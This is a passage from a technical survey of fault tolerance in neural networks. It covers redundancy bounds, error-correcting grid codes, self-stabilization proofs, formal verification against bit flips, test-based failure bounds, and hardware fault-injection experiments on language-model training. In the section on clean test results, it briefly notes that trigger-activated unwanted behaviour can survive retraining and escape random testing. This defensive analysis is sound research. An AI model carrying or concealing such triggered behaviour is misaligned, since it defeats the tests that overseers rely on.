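In the last case, the output is exactly right 99.9% of the time and zero otherwise, and the 999 idle neurons make no difference. In the middle case, the layer is only about as steady as one with 40 equal neurons. Each layer also adds to the variance, so one very narrow layer can become a single point of failure in an otherwise wide network.

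The average output is the same in all three cases, because crashes remove 0.1% of the total contribution on average, however many neurons share it. Extra width therefore reduces only the scatter. Training limits the effect of the missing contribution, because at a minimum of the training loss, small changes to the weights leave the average loss unchanged to first order. A crash amounts to a change in the weights, so rare crashes in a wide network raise the average loss only slightly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues see this as part of the reason networks are naturally fault-tolerant.

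Their experiments support the formula for the variance better than the formula for the mean. On networks that classify handwritten digits, the variance fell roughly as 1/*n*. They also trained networks with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and makes a network more tolerant of crashes. When the networks were ranked by dropout using the variance formula, 3.6% of pairs were in the wrong order. With the formula for the mean, 40.8% were wrong, which is not far from guessing.

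Running several copies of the network and taking the median output makes large errors even rarer. If a single copy exceeds the tolerated error with probability below one third, the probability that the median exceeds it falls exponentially with the number of independent copies. In one test, the target was a loss increase of at most 0.009, with a failure probability of one in 100,000. The algorithm met this target with 500 neurons in the first layer and 20 copies.

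The theory covers neurons that fail by outputting 0. A flipped exponent bit can instead make an activation so large that it can outweigh the contributions of all the other neurons in the layer, however wide the layer is. The proof also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU function because it replaces negative values with 0 and so has a kink at 0.

### Learning to tolerate faults

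In *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning*, Wu, Wang and Grama (2024) asked how many training examples are needed to find the most fault-tolerant network of a given architecture. Their model assumes that training is fault-free, but that a fault may replace the trained network's weights when it processes an input. A random fault draws the new weights from a fixed probability distribution that depends on the original weights. An adversarial fault makes the worst change for that input from a fixed list of *B* possible changes. The "faulty loss" is the expected loss under random faults, or the worst loss under adversarial ones.

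Their main guarantee is that, with high probability, the learning method finds a network whose average loss under faults is within a chosen margin γ of the lowest that any network of the same architecture achieves. Because this guarantee is relative, it holds even if some fault ruins every network of that architecture, in which case even the best network is useless under that fault.

For random faults, on the order of (*V* + log(1/δ))/γ² examples are sufficient, where δ is the permitted probability of failure and *V* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns a class of yes-or-no classifiers can fit. This bound is the same as for ordinary learning, so random faults do not make learning harder in this sense. With adversarial faults, the required number of examples can grow in proportion to *B*, even for a very simple class with *V* = 1.

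This would be hopeless for a network in which any set of connections might fail, because the number of such sets is astronomical. Wu and colleagues found a much better bound for deleted connections in networks of on-off neurons. For *d* inputs and *L* layers of *N* neurons, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the term for δ, it is

(*dLN*³ + *L*²*N*⁴ + *d*²*N*²)/γ².

The bound does not depend on how many sets of connections may fail, but it is very large. With 100 inputs and three layers of 100 neurons, the sum in brackets is 1.3 billion, for a network with about 20,000 connections. The result is important because it proves that the data requirement grows moderately with network size, but it gives no practical estimate of how much data to collect.

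The method also requires extra computation because it has to find the weights with the lowest loss under faults on the training examples. For adversarial faults, this means searching for the worst fault on every example. Wu and colleagues suggest approximating the solution with gradient descent but leave convergence as an open question. Because the method minimises only the loss under faults, it may also choose a network that is less accurate than another when no fault occurs.

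Each fault in this model lasts for a single input, unlike a flipped bit in a stored weight. Wu and colleagues mention a variant in which the adversary changes the network only once, at the start, but do not develop it.

### Networks built from error-correcting codes

Von Neumann's parts are on or off, whereas neurons in brains and analogue chips carry noisy continuous values. Repetition works poorly against such noise. Averaging *M* copies reduces noise with standard deviation σ only to σ/√*M*, so reducing it from 0.5 to 0.001 takes 250,000 copies. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) instead adapts a code that neuroscientists have observed in mammalian brains.

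Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any point of a regular lattice of positions. Different groups of grid cells have lattices with different spacings. Each group records the position only relative to its own lattice, but several groups together identify it. In one dimension, the code stores a number *x* as a list of phases, one for each spacing λⱼ:

φⱼ = *x*/λⱼ mod 1,

where "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. With spacings of 3, 5 and 7, the number 8 becomes 0.67, 0.60 and 0.14. To decode a list of phases, the network gives every permitted value of *x* the score

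Σⱼ cos(2π(*x*/λⱼ − φⱼ))

and chooses the value with the highest score. If the only permitted values are 0 and 8, and noise changes the phases to 0.77, 0.50 and 0.19, then 8 scores about 2.6 and 0 scores about −0.5. The decoder recovers 8 exactly, although all three phases were wrong. Every additional spacing makes a wrong choice less likely, and the number of spacings needed grows only with the logarithm of the target error.

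Designers of error-correcting codes normally assume that the decoder works perfectly. Zlokapa and colleagues build the decoder from noisy neurons as well. Groups of neurons repeatedly decode their inputs, perform a step of the calculation and re-encode the result. If the decoding succeeds, the newly encoded phases contain no noise from earlier steps, only fresh noise, much as in von Neumann's restoring stage.

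A network of faulty neurons can provably compute reliably if the noise σ and the probability *p* that a connection fails are both below certain positive thresholds. It can then evaluate a logical formula of *G* gates with an error probability of at most *q*, using a number of neurons proportional to *G* log(*G*/*q*).

The thresholds depend on the construction. For failures without analogue noise, a scheme that repeatedly takes the median of three copies tolerates failure rates of up to about 3.72%. To handle noise as well, Zlokapa and colleagues use noisy neurons to build NAND gates, which can be combined to compute any logical function. An earlier theorem shows that reliable computation is possible if each gate's error probability is below (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.09. In simulations with ten spacings and 3,000 copies of each phase, the gates' error probability stayed below this limit for noise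 of up to about 1.4 and failure rates of up to about 0.7. Both values are estimated to be about 0.5 in biological neurons.

These are lower bounds, since a better design might tolerate more. The redundancy is similar to that of von Neumann's bundles, because ten spacings with 3,000 copies each require 30,000 neurons to hold one encoded value. Zlokapa and colleagues chose the connections to implement the code, and they do not claim that ordinary training produces such a network. They also leave open whether the brain computes this way.

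### Why damage accumulates

All these results concern the output, so they describe what Arora and Kulkarni call masking. A majority vote returns the right answer but does not correct the copy that was wrong. The grid-code decoder corrects errors in the network's activations but does not repair a damaged connection. Any compensation by later layers also leaves the original fault in place.

The guarantees for repeated operations also assume that a part that has just failed is no more likely than any other to fail next time. This assumption is reasonable for activations but not for stored weights, where faults accumulate. Suppose each of three copies of a stored bit flips with probability 0.01 per day. The table gives the probability of reading the wrong value, assuming that voting and copying work perfectly.

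| Days | One copy | Three copies, vote on reading | Three copies, vote and overwrite every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 22.7% | 13.1% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 40.1% | 2.9% |

Without repair, three copies have lost almost all their advantage after 100 days. Gács (1986) wrote that information stored during a computation is "subject to decay and therefore must be actively maintained".

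Permanent faults accumulate in wide layers too. If 0.1% of a layer's working neurons fail permanently each day, almost 10% have failed after 100 days. In the example with equal contributions, the output has then fallen from 1 to about 0.90, whether the layer started with a thousand neurons or a million.

Redundancy allows recovery when a process uses the intact components to overwrite the damaged ones, as in methods that reconstruct weights from redundant data. The repair has to happen while enough components are intact. For example, suppose a bit is stored in three copies and a daily majority vote corrects any copy that disagrees. If two copies flip on the same day, the repair overwrites the only correct one, leaving all three wrong.

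## Limits on proving or measuring that a network has recovered

Proving that a system is self-stabilizing requires specifying which of its states are legitimate. This is easy for a file of stored weights but very hard for the behaviour of a language model.

### Potential functions

Computer scientists often prove convergence with a potential function, a number that measures how far a system is from its good states. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) requires this number to be zero in the good states and positive in all others, and allows only events outside the system, such as faults, to raise it.

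In Dijkstra's ring of three machines, exactly one machine can move in a legitimate state, so the number of machines that can move, minus one, is a potential function. A fault that changes the state from 0, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 0 raises this potential from 0 to 2. After a machine moves, it can't immediately move again, and only the next machine can become able to move, so a move never raises the potential. In this small ring, every move lowers the potential until it reaches zero, so recovery takes at most two moves.

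In larger rings, the number of machines able to move can stay the same for a while. If four machines hold 0, 1, 1, 2, machines 1 and 3 can move. After machine 1 moves, the ring holds 0, 0, 1, 2, and two machines can still move. A proof must also show that such delays end. Rickmann warns that this part easily becomes circular, because the step that lowers the potential often depends on earlier steps by other machines. A proof that takes those steps for granted may assume the convergence it is meant to show. Partly to rule out such gaps, *A Framework for Certified Self-Stabilization* (2016) checks potential-function proofs by computer.

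A potential function for each part of a system does not prove that the whole system recovers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and a client program that repeats any request still unanswered after four steps. The server has spare capacity at 30 new requests per step, but a long enough surge overloads it permanently, because it then uses its capacity on repeats of requests it has already answered. Each part would recover if the other were working normally. Similarly, separate convergence proofs for a network's weights and its optimizer state would not prove that training as a whole recovers.

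### Why training loss is a poor potential function

Under the contraction assumption of Qiao and colleagues, the distance to the best solution *x*∗ is a potential function for training. But nobody can compute this distance during a run, because *x*∗ is unknown until training finds it.

The training loss is available at every step, but it fluctuates even in a healthy run. Averaging over many steps largely removes the fluctuation. A more serious problem is that a network can have a low loss and still be in a bad state. If a network trains on wrong labels for a day, its loss on those labels falls while its behaviour gets worse. After the correct data return, the loss on them falls too, but networks with equal loss can have different weights and behave differently on inputs the data do not cover.

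Even when the training data include inputs that a damaged model handles badly, the average loss may barely change. If the loss rises by 5 on one in every 100,000 training inputs, the average rises by only 0.00005, which is hard to distinguish from the noise between batches.

A system can also settle in a wrong state. *Engineering Resilient Collective Adaptive Systems by Self-Stabilisation* (Viroli, Audrito and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network of devices that look for the smallest value any of them holds. Each device keeps adopting the smallest value it receives from its neighbours. If the true minimum is 3 and a fault briefly sets one device to −5, then −5 spreads to all of them and stays after the fault has ended, because no device ever adopts a larger value. Similarly, a loss curve that flattens again after a fault shows only that training has settled, possibly in a wrong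 state.

### Where an exact reference exists

After training, the stored weights have a single legitimate state. Operators can keep a copy of it, along with checksums, which are short numbers computed from the data that almost certainly change if the data change. For example, they might divide the 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-weight model into 1,000 blocks and store a 256-bit checksum for each. The number of blocks that fail the check is then a potential function, since reloading a damaged block lowers it by one. Random damage has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of leaving a block's checksum unchanged, so for practical purposes matching checksums prove state recovery.

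Checking the weights against a clean copy and stored checksums assumes that the copy, the checksums and the checking program all survive the fault. A match also proves only that the weights equal the reference. If a silent fault damaged the model before the operators computed the checksums, the damaged weights will pass every check.

An unfinished training run has no reference copy of the correct weights, because the correct weights for step 50,000 do not exist until a fault-free computation produces them. Operators can run the same steps twice and compare the results, but this doubles the computation for those steps, and on parallel hardware two correct results may differ slightly.

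Intended behaviour has no complete formal specification, though researchers can formalise parts of it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set based partly on the rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is not human. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier has to recognise the questions that call for this disclosure. For each question, the designers generated misspelled and reworded versions and drew the smallest box containing the lists for all of them. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

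The two best tools settled all 1,080 such cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. But the proofs cover classifiers with about 4,000 weights, not the language model that produces the numbers. The box also only approximates "every way of asking this question", so a new wording may fall outside it.

### Convergence in the limit

Dijkstra's ring reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves. Proofs of such convergence often use a potential function with whole-number values, as *Deterministic Self-Stabilizing BFS Construction in Constant Space* (2025) does. If the function starts at 20 and falls with every step, it reaches zero after at most 20 steps.

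Theories of training treat weights as continuous quantities, and a continuous quantity can fall forever without reaching zero. In the one-weight network, the weight's distance from the solution, 1.5, goes from 1 to 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and so on. A quantity can also fall at every step and stay far from zero, as in the sequence 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, which approaches 1. A proof of recovery therefore has to give a rate, such as the contraction factor, as well as show that the potential keeps falling.

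Even then, the guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of the solution. The one-weight network comes within 0.001 of 1.5 after five steps, and further correct steps keep it there. Weights within 0.001 of 1.5 can therefore serve as the legitimate states, but someone has to choose that tolerance. If small errors continue at every step, the neighbourhood must also be at least as large as the error floor they cause.

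Real computers store weights with finitely many bits, but this does not restore exact convergence. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart. If the one-weight network trains with a learning rate of 0.01 and rounds its weight to bfloat16 after every step, it stops at about 1.453, because the next update would be 0.00375, which is less than half the gap to the next number and is lost in rounding.

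### Distance in billions of dimensions

A neighbourhood needs a measure of distance, and the usual one is the parameter difference. In a large network, it is a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose that independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 disturbs each of 8 billion weights. The parameter difference is then about

√8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 8.9.

Changing one weight by 8.9 gives the same distance. Suppose a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs, each of size 1 and multiplied by its own weight. The noise typically shifts the sum by √4,096 × 0.0001, or 0.0064. If the changed weight belongs to this neuron, the sum shifts by 8.9, about 1,400 times as much. The single change may not always be worse, though, because the noise also disturbs every other neuron, and these errors can build up from layer to layer.

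The direction of the changes also matters. If all 4,096 weights change by 0.0001 with the same signs as their inputs, the sum shifts by 0.41, which is 64 times the typical shift from random changes of the same size. Gradients from bad data can push weights this way. However, swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections can move the weights a long way without changing any output.

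The distance between two sets of parameters is more informative when each parameter's change is weighted by how much it can affect the output. For one specially constructed network, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) bounds the change in the output by the sum of the parameter changes, each multiplied by an influence factor. The factor is 2 for weights that lead into hidden neurons, 1 for the constant added to the output, and 0 for one weight that has no effect. If the output is 0.5 above a threshold, changes to the hidden neurons' input weights that total less than 0.25 cannot push it below the threshold.

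### What formal verification can prove

A formal verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output. It tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample. The property might be that an image classifier's answer stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range.

In a ReLU network, each neuron either passes on its sum or outputs 0. For a fixed pattern of active neurons, the network is a linear function and easy to check, but 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an output in a given range is NP-complete. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) helps to explain why by turning a logical formula with *m* clauses into a ReLU network whose output can reach *m* only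 if some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, which no known method can do.

This result concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. When researchers first checked a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, some checks took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case. The table shows the best result on four of the other test sets that Ladner and colleagues report.

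| Networks | Weights and other parameters | Input values that vary | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database and video-streaming components | Up to 37 million | Up to 308 | All 194 properties proved |
| Image generators joined to a checking network | Up to 68 million | 5 | 8 proved, 12 refuted, 1 unsettled |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 proved, 39 refuted, 22 unsettled |
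| Image classifiers on deliberately hard cases | Not stated | All pixel values | 27 proved, 11 refuted, 22 unsettled |

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of a language model with 8 billion parameters. The competition's two transformer-based image classifiers had at most 76,000 parameters, because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible.

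Many verifiers base their proofs on exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds, so a case very close to the boundary may turn out differently in use. Verifiers also contain bugs. The winning tool gave one incorrect or unsupported answer on the main test sets, and the fourth-place tool gave 94.

### Certificates against changed weights

For recovery, the effect of changes to the weights often matters more than the effect of changes to the inputs. One approach uses the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other. If no permitted weight change can reduce the margin to zero, the network will still choose the correct class. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives worst-case bounds of this kind for changes to one layer, several layers or all of them. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations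 in Deep Networks* (2026) criticises these bounds as imprecise because they are based on the worst case in every layer. It instead derives a formula for the smallest weight change that breaks a network's robustness.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built a verifier for flipped bits in networks that store each parameter as a small integer. For example, flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes it from 85 to −43. The verifier takes one parameter at a time, replaces it with ranges containing all its possible flipped values, and calculates which outputs could result. If this rough calculation is inconclusive, the verifier uses an exact but slower method.

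For a network with about 130,000 parameters, the verifier proved 296 of 360 cases safe against up to four flipped bits in any one parameter. It found a damaging flip in 10 cases and ran out of time in 54. Zhang and colleagues checked only a sample of the parameters in larger networks, which had up to 6.1 million. On collision-avoidance networks, the verifier found damaging flips in 133 of 165 cases, although every property held before the flip. In each group of these cases, it proved an average of at least 98% of the parameters safe, so a single flip can make a network fail even when nearly every parameter is safe.

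These certificates prove tolerance of a fault, not recovery from it. They can still make recovery easier, because a repair preserves the certified property if it brings every weight back within the certified limits, even if it does not restore the exact values. For networks that have changed more, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses parts of the old proof to verify the new weights faster, but its experiments used small image classifiers.

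Certifying many uncertain weights at once is even harder. If two consecutive weights *a* and *b* are fixed, the output *abx* is linear in the input *x*, but if they are uncertain, the verifier must handle products of unknowns. Wurm proves that finding a damaging combination is then as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This remains true without ReLU neurons, and even if the permitted changes become very small as the network grows. The proof needs stored weights that the network uses in two places, and Wurm leaves open how hard the single-weight case is.

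### What clean test results show

For a large language model, developers have to rely mainly on tests. Suppose they draw 3,000 inputs independently from the model's normal use after a repair, and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, because a model with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. At 0.1%, a model that answers 10 million requests a day could still fail on 10,000 of them. To lower the bound to one in a million, developers would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

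The tests must also be independent, so 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions do not count as 3,000 tests. If the grader misses half of all failures at random, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 0.2%. Repeated repair attempts weaken the evidence too. If developers make 20 attempts that all leave the failure rate at 0.1%, and run 3,000 new tests after each, the probability that at least one attempt passes every test is about 64%.

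Showing that accuracy has returned to its old level is also difficult. If the original and repaired models answer separately drawn sets of 3,000 questions and each gets about 80% right, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about two percentage points, so a permanent loss of one point could easily go unnoticed. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the margin.

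Above all, the bound applies only to inputs like those tested. Some unwanted behaviour appears only in response to a particular trigger and can survive retraining. If the trigger occurs in one of every million inputs, 3,000 random tests have only a 0.3% chance of including it. Verification is also difficult, because a verifier would have to search the possible triggers as well as the inputs. Wurm proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can settle every such case with a number of ordinary robustness checks that grows only polynomially with problem size.

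## Experiments that inject hardware faults into training

In a fault-injection experiment, researchers know when the error occurred and can compare the faulty run with an otherwise identical fault-free run, which makes recovery easier to judge than in normal use. After a brief error, the training loss usually returns to its fault-free level. However, a large gradient error can slow training for thousands of steps after the hardware is working correctly again, because the error remains in the optimizer's running averages.

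### Single-bit errors on a simulated chip

For *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*, Yi He (2023) ran more than 2.9 million experiments on networks for image recognition, translation and other tasks. Each experiment used a software model of a chip to reproduce the effect of a single bit being wrong for one clock cycle, then continued training.

Depending on the network, 82.3% to 90.3% of the errors had no significant effect on the final accuracy. Most of these runs finished slightly more accurate than the fault-free ones, perhaps because the error acted as useful noise. Where accuracy was slightly lower, the error had usually occurred late in training. With 17% more training, these runs came within 0.5% of the fault-free accuracy. This fits the convergence bound, under which late disturbances add more training steps than early ones.

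Some of the remaining errors produced infinite values or NaN immediately, but others did damage that appeared only later. In one pattern, training accuracy fell slowly for 10 to 100 steps after the error and then stayed low. Yi He traced this to extremely large values in the optimizer's averages of past gradients. Accuracy was still low after twice the normal number of steps in every affected network except the translation model, even though these averages decay and training should eventually recover.

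In another pattern, training accuracy looked normal while test accuracy fell. Some networks rescale the values in each layer using a running average of the variance during testing, but not during training. An error that inflates this average can therefore lower test accuracy without affecting training accuracy.

Yi He's remedy compares the running averages with upper limits that fault-free training should almost never exceed. If an average exceeds its limit, the program repeats the last two training steps. The check added at most 0.025% to the training time. Altenbernd and colleagues doubt that fixed limits suit language models, whose gradients can vary widely and reach extreme values even without a fault.

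### Bit flips in matrix multiplications

Altenbernd and colleagues trained language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single Nvidia GPU. Their tool flips a chosen bit in an input to a matrix-multiply instruction and restores the input right after the instruction, so only the result is wrong. Researchers can choose where and when each error occurs, which they can't do when training on naturally faulty machines. A run with injected errors and its error-free counterpart use the same random seed and data order, so their weights are identical until the first error.

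Flipping an exponent bit in bfloat16 from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, 2^32, 2^64 or 2^128, in order from the lowest bit to the highest, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. In runs of 1,000 steps with the smallest model, flips of the three lowest exponent bits had no measurable effect, flips of the fourth and fifth raised the loss, and flips of the three highest produced NaN.

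The loss rose almost exclusively when the errors occurred in the backward pass. These errors raised the gradient norm, the length of the vector of all gradients, from about 2 to between 100 and 10^19, and sometimes to infinity. Errors in the forward pass could raise the attention scores, which determine how strongly each word attends to the others, to as much as 3 × 10^20, but the final loss hardly changed.

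The difference arises partly because an error in the backward pass goes directly into the weight update. *TrainSDC* also attributes it to gradients usually being much smaller than activations. For example, an activation of 0.5 has the exponent field 01111110. Flipping the fifth-lowest bit from 1 to 0 divides the activation by 65,536, which practically removes it. A gradient of 2^−30 has the exponent field 01100001, and flipping the same bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the gradient by 65,536. A missing value usually matters little in a sum of thousands, but one that is far too large can dominate it.

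The location of the error on the chip made hardly any difference. When Altenbernd and colleagues moved it across all 32 lanes of one processing unit and then to other units, the final loss stayed close to 4.6.

### Fault rate and duration

Altenbernd and colleagues tested how often errors have to occur to do lasting harm. They flipped the second-highest exponent bit in one computation of the backward pass at four rates. The table shows the smallest model's loss after 1,000 steps, averaged over ten random seeds.

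| Steps with an error | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

The large drop between the last two rows suggests that even nine correct steps let the network recover considerably. But these errors continued throughout the run, so the final loss includes damage from both earlier and recent errors.

A second experiment tested recovery more directly. A single fault began at step 500 and lasted for one to nine steps, leaving about 500 correct steps before the final measurement. By then, the loss was back at 4.30 after a one-step fault. It was 4.31 after three faulty steps, 4.32 after five, 4.33 after seven and 4.35 after nine. The models recovered most of the lost performance, but longer faults raised the loss more and took longer to recover from. Because the runs ended at step 1,000, they do not show whether the remaining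 gap would have closed.

### How a fault persists in AdamW

The optimizer state helps to explain why the recovery is slow. With the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, AdamW updates its averages of a weight's gradient *g* and of the gradient's square as follows:

*m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g* and *v* ← 0.999*v* + 0.001*g*².

Ignoring small corrections, it then moves the weight by the learning rate times *m*/√*v*. If a weight's gradient is 1 at every step, *m* and *v* are both 1, and each step equals the learning rate. If a fault then makes one gradient 1,000 times too large and nothing clips it, *m* becomes 0.9 + 100 = 100.9 and *v* becomes 0.999 + 1,000, or about 1,001.

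The next step is 100.9/√1,001, or about 3.2 times its normal size. The weight moves too far for about a dozen steps, until *m* has decayed, and overshoots by about 11 normal steps in total. After that, the large value of *v* makes every step too small.

| Steps after the fault | *v* (normally 1) | Step size for a normal gradient (normally 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 | 0.03 |
| 2,300 | 101 | 0.10 |
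| 4,600 | 11 | 0.30 |
| 6,900 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 9,200 | 1.1 | 0.95 |

The excess in *v* takes about 6,900 steps to decay to the normal level, because 1,000 × 0.999^6,900 is about 1. The movement lost over these steps adds up to about 5,600 normal steps. The loss may recover much sooner if the fault affects only a few weights, since the others continue to learn at full speed.

The duration depends heavily on the decay factor. *TrainSDC* uses 0.95 instead of 0.999 for the average of squares. With this setting, the same fault raises *v* about 50,000-fold, but the excess decays to the normal level in about 210 steps.

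Altenbernd and colleagues observed a similar sequence. The size of the updates jumped immediately after a fault. The loss then rose gradually over several steps before falling again and settling slightly above its previous level.

### What clipping and momentum reset can fix

Gradient clipping limits the size of a corrupted gradient before it enters the averages. If the gradient norm exceeds a threshold τ, the training program multiplies every gradient by τ divided by the norm. Altenbernd and colleagues set τ to 1. When they turned clipping off, a single corrupted gradient made the average *v* infinite for the affected weights. Dividing by infinity gives an update of zero, and an infinite average cannot decay, so those weights permanently stopped changing and training stalled.

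With clipping on, the same kind of fault caused repeated spikes in the loss, but training continued. Clipping limits only the norm of the whole gradient, so one entry can still be far too large. In a healthy step, a norm of 1 spread evenly over 60 million weights gives each weight a gradient of about 0.00013. If a fault makes one entry enormous, clipping reduces that entry to about 1, still about 7,700 times the normal size, and shrinks all the others to almost nothing. That weight's *v* rises about 60,000-fold, and the excess takes about 11,000 steps to decay to the normal level.

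Clipping also fails if the norm is infinite. This can happen even if every gradient is finite, because computing the norm requires squaring each entry, and the square of any entry above about 1.8 × 10^19 is too large for the usual 32-bit or bfloat16 formats. The program then multiplies all the gradients by τ/∞ = 0, which discards the whole batch. AdamW still updates the weights, but only with its average of earlier gradients, which may point in an outdated direction. If an entry is infinite, multiplying it by zero gives NaN.

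Altenbernd and colleagues warn that a corrupted gradient could do more harm when many machines train one model together. The machines combine their gradients before clipping, so one corrupted gradient could waste the work of thousands of processors for that step. The experiments used a single GPU and did not test this.

Another remedy is to clear the averages regularly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed it in *SPAM* for gradient spikes that occur without any known hardware fault. In language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, they found individual gradients up to 1,000 times their typical size. The training loss rose only slightly during the spikes, but setting these gradients to zero improved the final model, so the spikes were harmful.

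Their optimizer sets both averages to zero every 500 steps and then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps. This momentum reset limits how long a corrupted gradient can affect the averages and would also clear an infinite *v*. Between resets, the optimizer clips a weight's gradient if the square of the gradient exceeds 5,000 times that weight's *v*. In the example above, this would reduce the faulty gradient from 1,000 to about 71, so *v* would rise to about 6 instead of 1,001.

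Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. For the model with 60 million parameters, it was 34.09 with Adam (AdamW's close relative), 33.33 with norm clipping added and 30.46 with SPAM. For the largest model, the values were 16.13, 15.22 and 14.66. None of these runs contained injected hardware faults, and Altenbernd and colleagues consider it an open question whether momentum reset would help against them. A reset clears the averages but does not undo changes already made to the weights. It also discards useful information, and in tests of different intervals, resetting more often than every 500 steps made the model worse.

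### Recomputing the suspect step

Altenbernd and colleagues instead try to catch a harmful update and compute it again. Their method works in four stages:

1. At every step, the program calculates the typical size (the root mean square) of the weight updates in each group of weights and records the largest value, *R*.
2. It compares the change in *R* since the last step with the average change μ during the early part of training, when the learning rate is still rising.
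3. It raises an alarm if the change in *R* exceeds μ/(α√Δ*G*), where Δ*G* is the increase in the gradient norm and α sets the sensitivity. It also raises an alarm if the norm is infinite or NaN.
4. After an alarm, it recomputes the step from the same weights and data and then continues training.

With α = 0.05, an increase of 1 in the gradient norm triggers an alarm only if *R* changes by more than 20 times the average. If the norm increases by 100, a change of more than twice the average is enough. On healthy hardware, the recomputed step should give the same value as before, which shows that the alarm was false. After a hardware error, the new value will probably differ. The method can therefore repair a step without a clean copy of the result.

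To test the method, Altenbernd and colleagues trained all three models for 10,000 steps. About once every 100 steps, they injected a fault lasting one to five steps. The faults affected the two most sensitive computations in the backward pass.

| | 60 million | 350 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss without faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Final loss with faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
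| Final loss with faults and recomputation | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Seconds per step without detection | 0.98 | 3.93 | 11.61 |
| Seconds per step with detection | 0.99 | 3.95 | 11.68 |

The faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or about 30 to 40 steps per fault. Recomputation returned the loss to its fault-free level, which is performance recovery, and detection slowed training by about 1% or less. The method does not guarantee state recovery, because faults too small for it to detect still change the weights.

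The results are strong for this type of fault, but the test favoured the method because Altenbernd and colleagues, for simplicity, injected no faults during recomputation. On a real machine with an intermittent defect, the second attempt could also be wrong, and frequent recomputation could take so much time that operators would have to replace the chip.

The researchers also made faults much more frequent than in real systems to study many of them in a short time. They chose exponent bits that had a large effect but rarely produced NaN, and they tested only matrix multiplications, LLaMA-type models and AdamW. The runs covered the first 10,000 of a planned 100,000 steps, so they provide little evidence about faults late in training, when recovery may take longer.

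### Faults that barely move the loss

A fault can alter the course of training even if it barely changes the loss or the update size. *TrainSDC* looked for such faults by corrupting different parts of two small language models, with 124 million and 135 million parameters. In 1% of steps, it flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers. It recorded the largest rise in the loss and the difference that remained at the end.

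Among forward-pass faults, those in the queries and keys left the largest differences at the end of training, although their immediate effects were small. A transformer compares each word's query with the keys of other words to set a weight for each, then adds up their values in these proportions. Faults in the values caused large rises in the loss that mostly faded.

*TrainSDC* attributes the results to how the model converts comparisons between queries and keys into proportions that add up to 1. An enormous score therefore does not make the output enormous, but it can direct nearly all the attention to the wrong word. Gradients computed from this wrong pattern then push the weights in a different direction. This explanation accounts for the results, though the experiments do not trace each lasting difference to a particular change in attention.

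The finding is compatible with the small forward-pass effects that Altenbernd and colleagues measured. Their faults affected a much smaller part of the calculation, and in their runs the weights diverged from those of the twin even when the loss barely changed.

The protection method in *TrainSDC* computes all queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. To catch errors elsewhere in the forward pass, it checks whether the size of the values in selected layers grows very differently on one GPU than on the others. If either check raises an alarm, the method repeats the training step before updating the weights.

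In the backward pass, the method makes the gradients less vulnerable instead of looking for errors. It multiplies the loss by 2^15, which makes all the gradients 2^15 times larger, and divides them by the same factor before clipping. The gradient of 2^−30 in the earlier example becomes 2^−15, with the exponent field 01110000. Its fifth-lowest bit is now 1, so flipping it shrinks the gradient instead of enlarging it. Too large a factor would push the largest gradients towards infinity.

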